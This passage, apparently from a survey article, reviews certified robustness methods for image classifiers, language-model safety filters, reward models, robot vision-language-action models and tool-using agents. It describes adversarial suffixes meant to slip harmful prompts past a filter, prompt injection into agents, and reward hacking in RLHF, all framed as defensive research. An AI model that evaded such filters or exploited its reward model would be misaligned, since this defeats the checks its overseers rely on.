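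After fine-tuning, the models chose the correct tool for 67% of requests, up from 40%, so a stable choice can still be wrong. The certificate covers one tool call and does not bound the harm from a sequence of calls.

### Physical patches

A sticker can completely change the small part of an image that it covers. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a patch covering 2% of the area can make a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 55, which is far larger than any useful smoothing radius.

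*PatchCleanser*, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2022, defends against adversarial patches by masking parts of the image. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one hides any patch of the permitted size. The certificate holds if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, because some mask then removes the patch and adding any second mask still gives the correct label. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defender must know the maximum size of the patch but not its position or appearance.

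### Why text needs different noise

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so adding Gaussian noise directly to a token has no meaning. A defender can instead add the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The certificate then covers changes to the embeddings up to a certain distance, and replacing a single word may exceed that distance.

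Random deletion gives a certificate in terms of changed tokens. Suppose a defender deletes each token independently with probability d, and an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability dʳ, the defender deletes all r replacements, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most

1 − dʳ.

If d = 0.9 and r = 3, this is about 27 percentage points. An answer with 80% of the votes in a two-class task keeps its majority after three replacements but could lose it after four.

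Deleting nine tokens in ten leaves little of a short instruction, so the method suits long inputs better. *RS-Del* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) used random deletion to detect malicious software, and certified 91% accuracy against any 128 insertions, deletions or substitutions of bytes in a program file.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which gives a guarantee without random noise for a safety filter that detects harmful requests. If an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, the method runs the filter on the full prompt and on the versions with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the added tokens cannot hide a request that the filter would have caught without them.

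With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful prompts in this setting and accepted 94% of safe ones. The proof does not cover rewording the request or spreading it over several messages. The number of filter runs also rises steeply if the added tokens may be anywhere in the prompt. Checking every way to remove up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt takes about 167,000 runs.

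SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. In experiments, it reduced the success rate of a well-known attack to below 1% on several models. The accompanying theorem assumes that the attack's added text stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. Nobody can verify this for an attack that does not exist yet. Erase-and-check instead requires only a limit on the number of added tokens.

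### Answers without a fixed list

Randomised smoothing counts how often a model gives each answer under noise, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* adds a second model, called an oracle, to sort the answers into classes. The classes can be harmful and harmless, a robot's list of commands, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and leaves the text prompt unchanged.

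With two classes, the ordinary smoothing certificate covers the label that the oracle assigns. To relate this label to the true class, the paper assumes that the oracle errs equally often in both directions, with probability e below one half. If the oracle assigns a class to a share q of the answers, its true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

When q is above one half, p is at least q, so errors only make the certificate more cautious. This assumes that the errors are symmetric. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle mistakes 20% of the harmful ones for harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. It will label 56% of the answers harmless, although 55% are harmful.

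In tests with the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6, the average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. On four GPUs, answering for 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single answer.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) treats answering a question about a medical image as a single-step task, so its guarantee covers one complete answer. It adds randomised smoothing after training the model on attacked images. The model kept 84% accuracy under a standard attack, while ordinary fine-tuned models fell from 95% to about 25%. These figures measure resistance to that attack and are not certified accuracies.

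### Predictions with several distinct outcomes

Smoothing a continuous output usually means averaging it, which can produce a bad action from two good ones. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of those two paths goes straight into the obstacle.

 Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, developed a method that avoids this for models whose predictions are themselves random. The method works as follows:

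1. Run the model on many noisy copies of the input and group similar outputs into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, discard the most extreme values and average the rest.
3. Choose one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs.

The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the chosen output falls in a set of boxes, one around the main part of each cluster. It applies the smoothing formula to each cluster's share of the outputs. If a cluster contains 60% of the outputs, its share stays between 56% and 64% under a disturbance of size 0.1σ. A further calculation accounts for the finite number of outputs and the requirement that the shares add up to 100%.

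In one simulation of 100 drone flights, the original controller crashed 36 times, ordinary smoothing with trimmed averages crashed 41 times, and clustered smoothing crashed 10 times. Figueiredo and colleagues also predicted whether an oncoming driver would turn across a car's path. Decisions based on clustered smoothing were risky in 2.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for smoothing with trimmed averages.

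These improvements were measured and are not part of the guarantee, which covers the controller's output at one time step and does not bound the number of crashes over a flight. The guarantee also requires the clusters to stay the same for every input within the radius, so it would not directly cover a controller that forms new clusters from each attacked observation.

### Certified radii for reward models

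Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, raising its score while its answers get worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a certified radius to find scores that training should not rely on.

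Their method compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage A is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the model the wrong way. Here the disturbance changes the reward model's final layer of weights, and the input stays the same. The smallest change that can reverse the sign has size

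Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the list of features that the final layer receives for this answer and h̄ is the group's average. The formula is exact because the final layer is linear, and it needs no random sampling.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. For an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2, Δ is 0.25, so an ε of 0.1 reduces the answer's influence to 60%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and reverses the update.

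In tests on summarising posts and following instructions, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a separate reward model standing in for human preferences. The radius covers only errors in the final layer, so it does not guarantee good answers. If the features are misleading, a wrong sign can still have a large radius.

### Robot models that read images and text

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites results in which changing each pixel by up to 16/255 reduced the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, from 95% to under 5% on simulated tasks. The paper also derives an upper limit on combined capability and robustness, but the limit is too loose to predict how well current models can do.

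The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that certificates for vision-language-action models must cover whole trajectories because small errors compound. An attacker may also alter the images, the instruction and the robot's other sensor readings together, and the robot cannot wait long for each action.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the masking defence to whole episodes. Whenever the robot needs new actions, the system covers part of the image with one mask and computes the model's actions. It then adds each possible second mask in turn and checks that the actions stay similar. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so if every check passes, the chosen actions are close to those the model would choose with no patch in view. An episode is certified if all the checks pass every time.

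The guarantee covers patches that move or adapt during the episode, as long as they stay within the stated size in each camera image. It limits how far the actions can differ from those for a masked, patch-free image, but does not by itself guarantee that the robot completes the task. That also requires that staying this close to the patch-free actions always leads to success, a condition that Lu and colleagues state but do not prove for their robots.

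The table shows average results for four models under patch attacks in simulation. The last column counts episodes that both succeeded and passed every check.

| Model | Success with the defence | Success and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

Unlike certified accuracy, these percentages are not lower bounds for every possible patch, because another patch could make more checks fail, and the robot would then use an uncertified action. On a real robot arm, a patch reduced the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, but only 30% of the trials were both successful and certified, and there were only ten trials.

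The checks also require many runs of the model. With 64 masks, a setting that Lu and colleagues tested, certifying one set of actions takes at least 66 runs and can take more than 4,000.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a system that avoids the need to verify its large model. The large model's output goes to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons, which also receives simple safety measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the final action. A verifier looks for input regions where the small network never chooses a prohibited action, such as driving towards a nearby wall. Outside those regions, a runtime check called a shield replaces unsafe actions.

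| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no policy violated a safety rule in these tests. On a real robot, the shield prevented all collisions in 18 episodes, while 27.8% of episodes without it ended in a collision.

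The verified rules hold whatever the large model outputs, so they also cover attacks on the images and the instruction, but not attacks on the safety sensors. An attacker could also still send the robot to the wrong place. The verifier is probabilistic and establishes, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues bound violations over an episode by assuming a limit on how much time the robot spends in any small part of the input space. If an indoor robot spread all its time evenly over 1% of that space, their formula would allow violations at 39% of the steps.

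### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling external tools, for example to read a file or send a payment. Several recent certificates cover a single decision by such an agent. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) bounds the probability that an agent selects a suitable tool when someone has added misleading ones to its list. This probability is an average over a stated distribution of added tools, so the bound does not cover the worst possible tool. Even when the list always included a suitable tool, the certified upper bound on this probability stayed below 50%.

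*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies whether an action is permitted when the data a tool returns may contain small errors. Suppose an agent wants to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check and 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions check. The source label may be wrong, and the score may be off by up to 0.10.

If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is within the credit limit. If only the label is wrong, the score is 0.46, which is within the sanctions limit of 0.52. But if both are wrong, the score could be 0.56, which exceeds the sanctions limit. Using separate certificates for the two errors would therefore allow an unsafe transaction. CAGE rejects the transaction because it checks every possible label together with the full range of scores.

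When the rules are available as code, CAGE can certify the decision directly. When they are less explicit, it can certify a trained classifier, for example by Gaussian smoothing of the numerical fields, but the classifier may not match the rules. Delattre and colleagues state that the guarantee covers a single authorisation, not multi-step execution or resistance to prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an agent reads).

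*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a guarantee for the whole task by bounding the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of tool calls. The method describes each situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. A filter allows only certain tool calls in each situation, and the agent can always stop and hand over to a person.

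The method estimates from past logs how likely each call is to lead to each new situation, with a margin for sampling error. It then calculates the highest possible risk V with k calls remaining:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a and plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) × Vₖ₋₁(s′).

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. Because the formula assumes the most dangerous permitted call, the bound covers any language model behind the filter, including one that follows injected instructions. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the method allows for every outcome on a list that an engineer supplied.

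In a small test world with known probabilities, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei also tested a scripted agent and six language-model agents in a simulated file system, with prompt injections in some episodes. With the filter, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes. Without it, one agent based on a seven-billion-parameter model caused harm in 20.7% of episodes. That agent's success rate was 55.3% with or without the filter, since the filter prevents harm but cannot make an agent more capable.

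The guarantee assumes that the yes-or-no facts capture everything that affects what a tool call will do. If earlier events also matter, the risk can be higher. Baheri and Wei show that when history can change the outcome probabilities by at most η, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the bound over T calls grows by at most Tη/2. Over ten calls, an η of 0.01 adds up to five percentage points, as much as the entire risk they allowed in the file-system test. Logs can reveal such a dependence but cannot rule it out.
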